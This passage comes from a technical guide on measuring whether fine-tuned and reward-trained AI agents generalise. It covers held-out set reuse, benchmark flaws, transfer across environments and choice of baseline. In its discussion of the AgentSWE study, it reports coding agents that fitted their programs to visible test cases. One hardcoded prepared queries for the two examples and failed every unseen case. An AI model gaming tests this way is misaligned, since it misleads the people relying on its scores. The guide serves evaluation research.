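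Their main algorithm, *Thresholdout*, needs two sets of tasks, an open one that the team may study freely and a closed one. (Dwork and colleagues call the closed set a holdout, but it serves as a validation set.) For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, it returns the open-set average. The team learns only that the closed set roughly agrees.
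3. If they differ by more, it returns the closed-set average with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The guarantee covers m questions, given a tolerance τ, a budget B and a failure probability β. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the candidate's true average as long as fewer than B candidates have overfitted the open set by more than τ/2. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the closed set, because the answers in step 2, where the two sets agree, reveal almost nothing about the closed set.

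The constants, however, are large. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the simpler of the paper's two bounds requires about 14 million closed tasks. A team with 500 tasks can still copy the design, but the theorem gives it no guarantee.

It should also choose the open set with care. In almost any successful run, scores on tasks that the model trained on will be higher than scores on the closed set, and each such gap uses up budget. An ordinary validation set is a better choice, and the theorem still applies.

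The *Ladder* needs only one set. It was designed for leaderboards, where what matters is the best score so far. For each new candidate:

1. It computes the candidate's score on the hidden tasks.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and five successive candidates really score 60, 63, 58, 66 and 69. The team sees 60, 60, 60, 65 and 65. It doesn't learn that the second candidate scored slightly higher than the first or that the third scored slightly lower, so it can't build on differences that may be noise.

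Scores lie between 0 and 100, so a 5-point margin allows only about 20 improvements, however many candidates the team submits. Blum and Hardt use this to limit the number of possible histories. They prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the published best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if each candidate depends on all the earlier answers. This bound is also loose for small sets. With a 5-point margin and 20 submissions, guaranteeing a score within 15 points requires on the order of 10,000 tasks.

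Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the margin from the data. It compares the new candidate with the previous best on each of n tasks and publishes the new score only if the improvement is larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose that, of the 100 shop tasks, a new checkpoint solves 8 that the previous best failed and fails 3 that the previous best solved. The improvement is 5 points and the margin is about 3.3, so the new score is published. Blum and Hardt describe the test as a heuristic, since it is lenient and doesn't correct for repeated use.

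A Ladder gives less protection when several people each use their own. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Three engineers tuning the same model should therefore share one record of the best score.

### Why years of reuse did so little harm

By this reasoning, scores on well-known machine learning benchmarks should quickly have stopped reflecting performance on new data, because thousands of researchers tuned their models against the same public test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that had been in heavy use for almost ten years. They built a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew images from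 the same sources and gave annotators the same instructions, ending with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Write A for accuracy, S for the old test set and S′ for the new one. D and D′ are the distributions that the two sets came from. The drop in accuracy then splits into three parts:

$$A_S-A_{S'}=\underbrace{(A_S-A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(A_D-A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(A_{D'}-A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

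The *adaptivity gap* is the inflation caused by making choices based on S. The *distribution gap* is a real difference in performance between the two sources of images. The last part is chance variation from sampling the new set, which no model has been adapted to.

All the models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, as in these examples:

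| Test | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Sampling error is only about one point on 10,000 images, so it can't explain drops this large. The adaptivity gap doesn't fit the results either. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning against the old test sets, so they should have lost the most on new images if their progress wasn't real. They actually lost less than the older models, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, compared with 1.1 on ImageNet.

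This leaves the distribution gap as the explanation. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by building a version of their test set from only the easiest images in their candidate pool. Small differences in how annotators filtered the photographs had evidently made the new test set harder than the original. The argument doesn't exclude an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model, because that wouldn't change the ranking, but it does rule out the idea that years of apparent progress were only overfitting.

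Competitions on the website Kaggle offer a cleaner comparison. Kaggle divides the hidden labels into two parts, using one for public scores during the competition and the other for the final ranking. Both parts come from the same data, so there should be hardly any distribution gap. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on predicting photo quality and found little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) extended the comparison to 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

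Part of the explanation is the size of the test set. At 80% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the best of 1,000 equally accurate, independent models would score only about 1.3 points above its true accuracy. Competing models also make many of the same mistakes, which makes the gap smaller. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it.

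### Whether this reassurance carries over

In reward fine-tuning, one run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and a sweep over settings multiplies them. Validation sets are often much smaller than in those cases, because each task may take an agent many minutes and cost real money. A team fine-tuning a language model can also read every failed attempt and change the reward in response, whereas a Kaggle competitor sees one number per submission. A page of transcripts contains far more information about the validation tasks than a score does, and neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder limits what people learn by reading it.

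However, checkpoints from one run resemble each other, which reduces the inflation from selecting the best one. Some gains are also too large for selection to explain, such as the 72.6 points that Xi and colleagues' small model gained on the shopping tasks it trained on. Inflation is most concerning when a modest gain is measured on a small validation set after a long search.

Two studies from 2026 are close to this situation, although both optimise prompts or code rather than the model's weights. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches a collection of articles and writes reports with citations. A second model read the agent's attempts on 24 training tasks, together with written feedback, and rewrote the agent's prompts. Another 24 tasks were used for validation and 500 for the final test, and no topic appeared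 in more than one set. The optimisation produced seven versions of the prompts, including the original.

| | Original prompts | Winning prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation reward (24 tasks) | 0.672 | 0.874 | +0.202 |
| Test reward (500 tasks) | 0.702 | 0.781 | +0.079 |

The improvement was real, but reporting only the validation score would have made it look 2.6 times as large. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference, even though nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. The prompt gained only 0.090 on those exact questions, about the same as on new topics, so the list didn't help even where it should have helped most. It could hardly have raised the validation score either, since the training and validation sets shared no topics.

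Lumer and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the winner's curse, which is consistent with the scores. The winner scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the test. Individual rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.28, which gives a standard error of 0.058 on 24 tasks. With that error, the best of seven equally good, independent candidates would score about 0.08 too high. The rest of the discrepancy comes from the original prompts, which happened to score 0.030 lower on validation than on the test. In two more runs, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.160 and 0.034, so a team can't measure the inflation once and subtract it from later results.

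In the other study, the gap was much wider. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent had to build an agent from scratch, using a written specification and two example cases. It could submit its work up to ten times for a score and feedback on those two cases. The researchers then tested the finished agent on six unseen cases. Eleven of these runs ended with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones.

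Selection inflation explains only part of that drop of more than 80 points. Some of it is a distribution gap, because the unseen cases were designed to test parts of the specification that the examples left out. Many products also failed to run. Across all the products built from nothing, not only those eleven, 58% of the traced runs on unseen cases failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. And some coding agents had fitted their programs to the examples. One wrote a database tool that recognised phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries prepared for them. Its final score was 96 points on those two cases, and it failed all six others.

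Wang and colleagues' five optimisation tasks separate these causes better, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The coding agents started with a working agent, and the researchers kept the version that scored highest on 10 to 50 visible cases. Over 25 runs, the chosen version gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. In 19 runs, the winner led the runner-up by at most one solved case, so luck must have decided many of the choices. But in 14 runs, the researchers found code specialised to the visible cases. In the most extreme example, the score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the unseen ones.

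The reassuring results from image classification therefore don't apply to small sets and well-informed searches. In both studies, a fresh set from a similar source was enough to reveal most of the false gain.

### When a public benchmark stops being useful

Public benchmarks for language models can fail for reasons other than selection. In an early check in 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest did about equally well on both sets. Leading models have since come to solve nearly all of GSM8K, and developers have moved on to harder tests.

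One of those was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The original SWE-bench had been public since late 2023. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warned that developers often tuned their *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) on parts of the benchmark, which is selection on a test set. In response, it introduced an automated system that collects new tasks and a leaderboard that its own team runs.

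In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, stopped reporting scores on it. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any flaws in the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions, a sign that the models had seen those solutions in training.

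OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a similar audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Although neither audit measured an adaptivity gap, both are relevant to deciding when to retire a test. As the score approaches the share of sound tasks, further gains increasingly come from guessing what a faulty test requires or from already knowing the answer.

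### A procedure

A team can put most of this into practice without any special software.

1. **Divide the tasks before training starts.** Split by source, such as the customer, article or code project, so that related tasks stay together. Set aside a training set, a validation set, a locked held-out set and a reserve that comes from the same source as the locked set. Divide the locked set and the reserve at random.

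2. **Make the validation set large enough for the search.** With 20 equal candidates and a success rate near 0.7, it takes about 300 tasks to keep the expected inflation below 5 points. If that costs too much, test fewer candidates and expect a larger correction.

3. **Lock away more than the answers.** The people and programs that choose prompts, rewards or checkpoints should not see the held-out tasks, the grading code or any transcripts from them. Someone outside the team, or a separate service, should run the tests and return only an overall score.

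4. **Use the validation set freely, but keep a record.** Reading failures on it is often the best way to find a fault in the training. Log every score that anyone looks at, including those from automated sweeps. Replace the current best checkpoint only when a new one beats it by a clear margin, and have everyone on the project share the same record.

5. **Query the locked set once per claim.** First write down which checkpoint won and how the team will judge the result. Then score that checkpoint and the starting model on the locked tasks, and report those scores whatever they are. The uncertainty in this one comparison still needs an ordinary confidence interval. If the team must have an answer midway, it should ask for a yes or no to a question fixed in advance, such as whether the gain is above 5 points, and count the query. The theorems don't supply a safe number of queries for a set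 of a few hundred tasks, so the allowance should be very small.

6. **Retire the locked set when it has influenced a choice.** If a disappointing result leads the team to change the reward and train again, the next claim needs a new locked set. The same applies once someone on the team has read the tasks or they have leaked into training data. Retire a set too when an audit finds that faulty tasks make up much of what the model still fails.

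7. **Use the reserve to check for wear.** Before retiring a set that the team has queried several times, score the same checkpoint on the reserve. Both sets come from the same source, so any difference beyond sampling error is an adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They had to rebuild the test sets years later, and so could not fully separate the effects of reuse from those of slightly harder photographs.

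## Choosing held-out tasks that differ in known ways

The locked set in that procedure shows whether the database team's gain on shop tasks is real. To find out how far the gain extends, the team also needs tasks that differ from the training tasks in known ways.

The hospital tasks don't help much with this. Their topic is new, but so is the layout of their tables, and either could explain why the score stayed at 40. The team could separate the two by writing hospital tasks in the shop layout and shop tasks in the hospital layout. Suppose the gains, in points, came out like this:

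| | Shop layout | Hospital layout |
|---|---|---|
| Shop topic | +20 | +3 |
| Hospital topic | +18 | 0 |

The layout would then be the obstacle, and the obvious next step would be to train on more layouts. If the +18 and the +3 were swapped, the topic would be the obstacle. Every cell except the first is "OOD", but their average of +7 does not represent any of them well.

Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, make this kind of separation formal for agents that manage simulated farms. They describe what the agent deals with directly as a *schema*, Σ = (Σ_O, Σ_A, Σ_R), which lists what it observes, which actions it can take and what its objective is. Conditions such as weather and prices make up the context z, which comes from a distribution q(z). A test can then differ from training in two ways:

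$$\text{context: }\;\Sigma_{\text{train}}=\Sigma_{\text{test}},\;\;q_{\text{train}}(z)\neq q_{\text{test}}(z)\qquad\qquad\text{schema: }\;\Sigma_{\text{train}}\neq\Sigma_{\text{test}}$$

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for agents that call software tools, separating changes in the user's request, in the tools, in what the tools return, and in the whole domain at once. They also point out that errors accumulate when an agent acts over many steps, because one misread result stays in its history and affects every later decision. A small difference between tasks can therefore cause a large drop in the score.

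The differences below are ordered roughly from near to far by how much of the task changes. A model can still pass a far test and fail a nearer one.

### New instances

The held-out test closest to training uses new tasks from the same source. A gain on these tasks shows that the model did more than memorise its training tasks. If scores rise only on the training tasks, the training set was probably too small or too repetitive, as it was for the robot that learned to read only the maps it had seen.

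Such a test can't rule out that a gain comes from habits that work throughout the source. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) note that a model might exploit features such as the tool format, the way the grader reads answers, and the task templates. Held-out tasks from the same environment share all three, so the researchers treat their own 40 held-out tasks as a check that the training pipeline works. The number solved rose from 4 (10.0%) to 11 (27.5%).

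Overlap at this level usually consists of near-copies, such as 50 shop tasks from one template that differ only in the product name. Like other related tasks, near-copies belong on the same side of the split.

According to Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises shows this kind of near transfer. They would count even a move from shopping on Amazon to eBay as in-domain.

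### Harder instances

Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each of their five environments into easy and hard ones, then trained models on one group and tested them on both. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the hard tasks:

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
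| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

The WebShop gain mentioned earlier is 60.1 points, and training directly on the hard tasks gained only four more. The SearchQA gain of 10.7 points is much smaller, but the last column shows that even direct training on hard questions gained only 16.6. A team that can train a second model directly on the target tasks can find out how much there was to gain.

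Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks by the 7B model's own success rate, which may have introduced a bias. Some tasks will have landed in the hard group because the model was unlucky on them, and if the same attempts supplied the "before" score, that score is a little too low. This can't explain much of the WebShop result, because the 3B model, which wasn't used to sort the tasks, went from 10.6 to 75.3 on the same hard tasks.

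The easy and hard shopping tasks use the same site and the same two actions, searching and clicking. A model that learned to operate the site would improve on both, even if it got no better at judging products. So a gain on the hard tasks shows that the improvement isn't confined to easy cases, but it is only weak evidence that the model would improve on a different shopping site.

A model may fail on harder tasks because they need a skill the easy ones never exercised. The tasks may also only seem hard because they are ambiguous or have faulty graders, so someone should solve a sample of them by hand.

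### New topics and surroundings

Some held-out tasks change the content of the task but keep the tools and the goal the same. Gui and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to decide when to fertilise and irrigate. They trained one version only on normal weather, then tested it on droughts, wet spells, heat and cold. It beat the untrained model under every kind of weather in all three training runs. Other versions, trained on 4, 8 or 16 crops, improved on four crops they had not been trained on, though the gains varied a lot from crop to crop.

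For a robot, the nearest equivalent of a new topic is a new scene. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, applied reinforcement learning to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One model learned to pick up objects and place them on receptacles in a simulator, and the researchers then varied different parts of the task:

| Test | Success before | Success after | Gain |
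|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 40.1% | 90.9% | +50.8 |
| Mostly new backgrounds and textures | 40.2% | 68.0% | +27.8 |
| Unfamiliar or distracting objects | 16.6% | 34.5% | +17.9 |
| Changed positions and disturbances | 22.4% | 45.4% | +23.0 |

All three gains are real but much smaller than the gain in training conditions. In a second simulator, the robot trained in three scenes and was then tested in a fourth with different lighting, textures and layout. Its success rate there rose from 61.3% before reinforcement learning to 79.1% after.

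The gap on new backgrounds probably comes from which parts of the model were trained, not from the reward. To save memory, Chen and colleagues froze the part that processes images and trained only the part that produces movements, so the model had little opportunity to adapt to new textures. A team that sees a partial gain should check which parts of its model the training could change.

Held-out and training tasks can also share a topic in less obvious ways. The Chinese-language benchmarks in *DeepSeekMath* differ from the training tasks in language but still test mathematics, so gains on them show transfer across languages, not subjects.

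### New formats and interfaces

An interface test keeps the underlying problem and changes how the agent sees it or acts on it. Lv and colleagues built several such tests around simple questions about places and calculations:

- The label for a tool's inputs changes from "arguments" to "args".
- A random identifier replaces the tool's name, so the agent has to read its description.
- A tool keeps its familiar name, but its description now forbids using it.
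- Results arrive as a Markdown table or a raw log instead of in the usual structured format.
- A tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplies by 0.1, and its description gives the new rule.

Because each test changes one thing, a failure is easy to interpret. An agent that still answers with the 0.5 rule has memorised the tool instead of reading its description. Lv and colleagues found that both reward-trained and imitation-trained models got worse under such changes. The reward-trained models were better at relying on a tool's meaning but had trouble recognising when a task couldn't be solved.

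The farming agents still scored well after most changes to what they observed. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and a fixed set of agronomic rules scores 1, the trained model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 when Gui and colleagues renamed the data fields, made them anonymous, added extra ones or removed less important ones. Its score fell to 0.94 when they removed the four fields that show whether the crop needs anything.

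That last result is partly a fault of the test, since no agent can respond to a need it can't see. But the untrained model scored 0.45 higher on average with the same fields missing, so training may also have made the model worse at coping without them. Results varied too much across the three training runs to be sure. Before using a changed interface as a test, a team should confirm that a competent person could still do the task with it.

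Overlap with training can even determine whether a model gains or loses on a held-out task. Gui and colleagues tested two models on the same unfamiliar menu of actions, which offered nitrogen and water. One had trained on a menu containing both, along with other nutrients, and gained 0.29 over the untrained model. The other had trained on nitrogen and water only in separate menus and lost 0.44. Each menu also ran through its own software layer, so the cause isn't certain, but calling the test menu "unseen" leaves out how much it overlapped with each model's training.

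A missing list of options may also explain the worst result in Xi and colleagues' experiments, in which training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score by 18 points. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, but the version of WebShop they used doesn't. After reading the model's attempts, they concluded that it had come to depend on the list. Adding a list to WebShop would test this directly. The version Liu and colleagues used includes one, so the two papers' WebShop scores come from different tests.

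### New environments

A new environment usually changes the topic, the interface and the consequences of actions together. This makes it a more realistic test of general skill, but a failure is harder to explain. Across all ten of Xi and colleagues' single-environment runs, the gain in the training environment ranged from 14.9 to 78.6 points, while the average change in the other four ranged from −3.2 to +6.7. These are the 7B model's changes, with the training environments in bold:

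| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |
| Average when trained elsewhere | +3.9 | −0.1 | +4.2 | −1.4 | +10.6 |

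The choice of held-out environment can change the conclusion about transfer. Every model improved on BabyAI, so a team that tested transfer only on BabyAI would have concluded that any training transfers. If it had tested only on SearchQA or ALFWorld instead, it would have concluded that training hardly transfers.

Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they need little background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA are harder because they accept only exact actions and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens." These properties can't fully explain the difference, because Xi and colleagues' own summary of the environments gives TextCraft and ALFWorld the same value on all five properties it lists, including strictness, feedback and background knowledge.

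Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by more than it raised the SearchQA score. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar, whereas the trained one had learned to write short, specific queries. Training on WebShop helped much less on SearchQA, adding 2.1 points. So no single "distance" between two environments predicts transfer in both directions.

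Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from a similar design. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). In one run, they trained on WebShop, starting from a model they call V2. The scores below are success rates averaged over the last four checkpoints.

| Environment | Before | After | Change | In V2's earlier training? |
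|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 38.3 | 67.0 | +28.7 | Yes |
| ALFWorld | 21.9 | 17.0 | −4.9 | Yes |
| SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.8 | −4.2 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.0 | −5.1 | No |

The three runs that trained on the other environments from V2 also lowered every score outside their own environment.

The original Llama model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it some supervised fine-tuning on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The model had therefore practised ALFWorld and SciWorld shortly before the reinforcement learning run on WebShop, which included neither. Only Sokoban was absent from both stages of training.

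What the model had practised in the warm-up affected which environment lost more of its score. Liu and colleagues also ran the WebShop training from V1, a starting model without the warm-up. From there, ALFWorld fell from 25.8 to 10.8, a 58% loss, while Sokoban barely moved, from 12.5 to 12.8. With the warm-up, ALFWorld lost 22% and Sokoban lost 36%. A team that wants to know how training affects performance in environments it hasn't thought of needs at least one test environment that it hasn't used at any stage of its own training.

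The same nominal shift can therefore produce very different results. Training on WebShop raised the ALFWorld score of Xi and colleagues' 3B model by 9.9 points but lowered that of their 7B model by 2.4. For Liu and colleagues, the change was −4.9 points from V2 and −15.0 from V1. The papers differ in models, prompts and scoring, so these numbers don't measure the effect of any one factor, but results this varied make it risky to rely on another team's result instead of running the test.

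A model can also score higher in a new environment because it has learned the output format rather than the task. Gui and colleagues tested six transfers between crop simulators, and four made the model worse than before training. The other two were gains in a simulator called DSSAT, where the untrained model had scored zero because it broke the required output format on every decision. Counting unreadable answers before and after training would be an easy way to detect this problem.

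### Whether resemblance predicts transfer

Liu and colleagues found that a team can't predict transfer from how similar two environments seem. SciWorld involves much the same handling of objects as ALFWorld, but in a laboratory instead of a house. Yet starting from V2, the SciWorld score was 10.0 after training on ALFWorld, compared with 13.8 after WebShop and 13.0 after Sokoban. Realism didn't help either, as training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved other skills better than training on ALFWorld's simulated household did.

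They propose two other properties of the training environment. *State information richness* is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure by the average number of characters. *Planning complexity* is how long and difficult a plan the task needs. They measure it by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50.

| Training environment | Rank for preserving other skills | Characters per state | Average attempt length |
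|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 1 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two best environments score fairly high on both properties, and the other two are each low on one. But the evidence is thin, and Liu and colleagues call it indicative. Neither property alone gives the right order. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between two rankings and 0 means none, richness scores 0.4 and attempt length 0.6. With only four environments, even perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in 24, and considering several properties makes a chance match more likely.

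Another problem with the second measure is that it mostly reflects how often V2 failed, since failures count as 50 steps. Ranking the environments by V2's failure rate gives the same order as ranking them by attempt length, so we can't use these data to distinguish needing more planning from being harder for V2.

A simpler rival explanation is that the more a model learns in training, the more it loses elsewhere. The order of the in-domain gains, from smallest to largest, agrees with the ranking better (0.8) than either proposed property does. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training longer on Sokoban and SciWorld. Sokoban's in-domain gain rose from 35.7 to 68.4 points, passing ALFWorld's 60.6, but both environments kept their places in the ranking. That counts against the explanation, though most scores elsewhere did fall further. They also added irrelevant text to the states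 during training, which generally improved scores elsewhere and is better evidence for richness than the ranking is.

When choosing tests, a team shouldn't rely on how familiar an environment looks to judge how hard a test it will be.

### New goals

When a held-out task has a new goal, the agent must achieve something it was never rewarded for. Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 robot tasks, training on 45 and holding out five. Success rose steadily on the training tasks but fluctuated on the held-out ones without clearly improving, although the robot kept the ability it had started with. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the robot better at carrying out movements but did little for its ability to take on new tasks.

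Five tasks are too few to establish that as a general rule, and the new tasks changed the workspace as well as the goal. But the contrast with the changed scenes is striking, and a team that tested only those scenes would have missed it.

The farming agents did better. Gui and colleagues trained one model only to maximise yield, then prompted it to pursue profit, careful water use or careful nutrient use. It beat the untrained model on all of these goals in every run. The goals overlap somewhat. Profit is yield minus the cost of inputs, so growing more crop helps with profit too. The same fertilising and watering decisions also serve every goal, whereas the robot's five held-out tasks could require movements it had never practised. It helps to state whether a new goal needs new actions or only a different use of familiar ones.

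The most informative goals to test are those for which the trained habit is wrong. The database team, which rewards its model for producing a query that returns the right rows, could include questions that the tables can't answer, where the right response is to explain what is missing. A model that has learned to always produce a query would fail these questions, even if it passed every test of topic and layout.

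### Other people's benchmarks

An external benchmark differs from the training tasks in nearly every way at once, including who wrote the tasks and the grader. Mehta and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long office-style tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and command lines, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. They tested it on five external benchmarks.

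| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own held-out tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with users who need help) | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work on a command line) | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

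All five external scores rose, which is some of the better evidence that training on one kind of work can help with another. None of the 363 tasks was about software engineering, yet both coding benchmarks improved. Consistent with this, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts on 731 matched software tasks, up from 37.5%, although training had never explicitly rewarded testing.

Mehta and colleagues report that their training tasks were inspired by Toolathlon and reused some of its tool software, and that they considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the model to train. The largest external gain was also on Toolathlon. The command-line benchmark partly overlaps with training too, because some training tasks used a terminal. SWE-Bench Pro overlaps least with the training tasks.

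The experiment was a single run, and it doesn't separate the two stages of training. The supervised stage used 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so some or all of the transfer may come from imitation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the two stages combined, but weak evidence about reward training alone.

### A plan for the held-out sets

Few teams can run a full set of tests for every difference, so they should start by considering where people will use the model. If the database product will only serve shops, most of the tests should cover new shops and harder queries. If the team wants to claim that the model writes better queries in general, it also needs to test the later rows of the table, with more than one new environment. Each row should get its own score, since Gui and colleagues warn that a single figure for generalisation can hide the one change that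 makes the model fail.

Before training, the team should write down what changes and what stays the same in each held-out set. It should also check for overlap with all the earlier training data it can access, including data from supervised warm-ups.

| What changes | Example for the database team | What a gain supports | What a failure may mean | Overlap to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | Unused tasks from new shops | The model learned more than its training tasks | Too few training tasks, or too little variety | Shared templates and near-copies |
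| Difficulty | Shop queries that combine five tables instead of two | The gain extends beyond easy cases | A skill the easy tasks never needed, or faulty tasks | "Hard" tasks that are only longer |
| Topic | Hospital records in the shop layout | The skill isn't tied to shops | Reliance on shop vocabulary | Hospital tasks in an earlier training stage |
| Interface | Shop records in the hospital layout, with renamed columns | The model reads the table definitions | Memorised names, or information missing from the new layout | The old layout under new labels |
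| Environment | Two other database systems with their own rules and error messages | The skill survives several changes at once | Any of the causes above, so add tests that change one thing | Warm-up data, shared tools, and gains that come only from formatting |
| Goal | Questions that the tables can't answer | The model follows the request, not just the rewarded habit | A habit of always writing a query | Goals that the old behaviour already serves |

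## Choosing the model to compare against

Measuring a gain or loss on a held-out set requires comparing the model's score with an earlier model's, and a fine-tuned model usually has several earlier versions. Suppose the database team runs SFT on example queries and then reward training. The hospital score is 40 at the start, peaks at 52 partway through SFT, falls to 43 by the end of SFT, and is 49 after reward training.

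| Compared with | Change | What the team could report |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (40) | +9 | A gain from the whole sequence of training |
| Last SFT checkpoint (43) | +6 | A recovery, since the model had already reached 52 |
| Best SFT checkpoint (52) | −3 | A loss since the middle of SFT |

All three rows accurately describe the same run. Some of the published disagreement over whether reward training transfers better than SFT comes from researchers choosing different rows.

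### Where the slogan came from

The claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which used two tasks where changing a rule exposes memorisation.

One is the card game described earlier, in which four numbers must make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. Given 1, 3, K and 6, a correct answer is (10×3)−(6÷1) under the training rule and (6×(13−1))÷3 under the test rule. A model that has learned "a king is 10" as a fixed fact will fail the test however good its arithmetic is.

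The other is a navigation task, in which the model follows written directions through city streets. It learns to answer with compass directions, such as "north", but the OOD test requires relative ones, such as "right". Both tasks also have versions with images, which allow tests of visual changes.

Reward training did better under the new rules, but it started from a model that had already been through SFT, so the comparison is between the last two stages of training. It doesn't show whether an earlier SFT checkpoint would have done just as well.

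### SFT can pass its best point unnoticed

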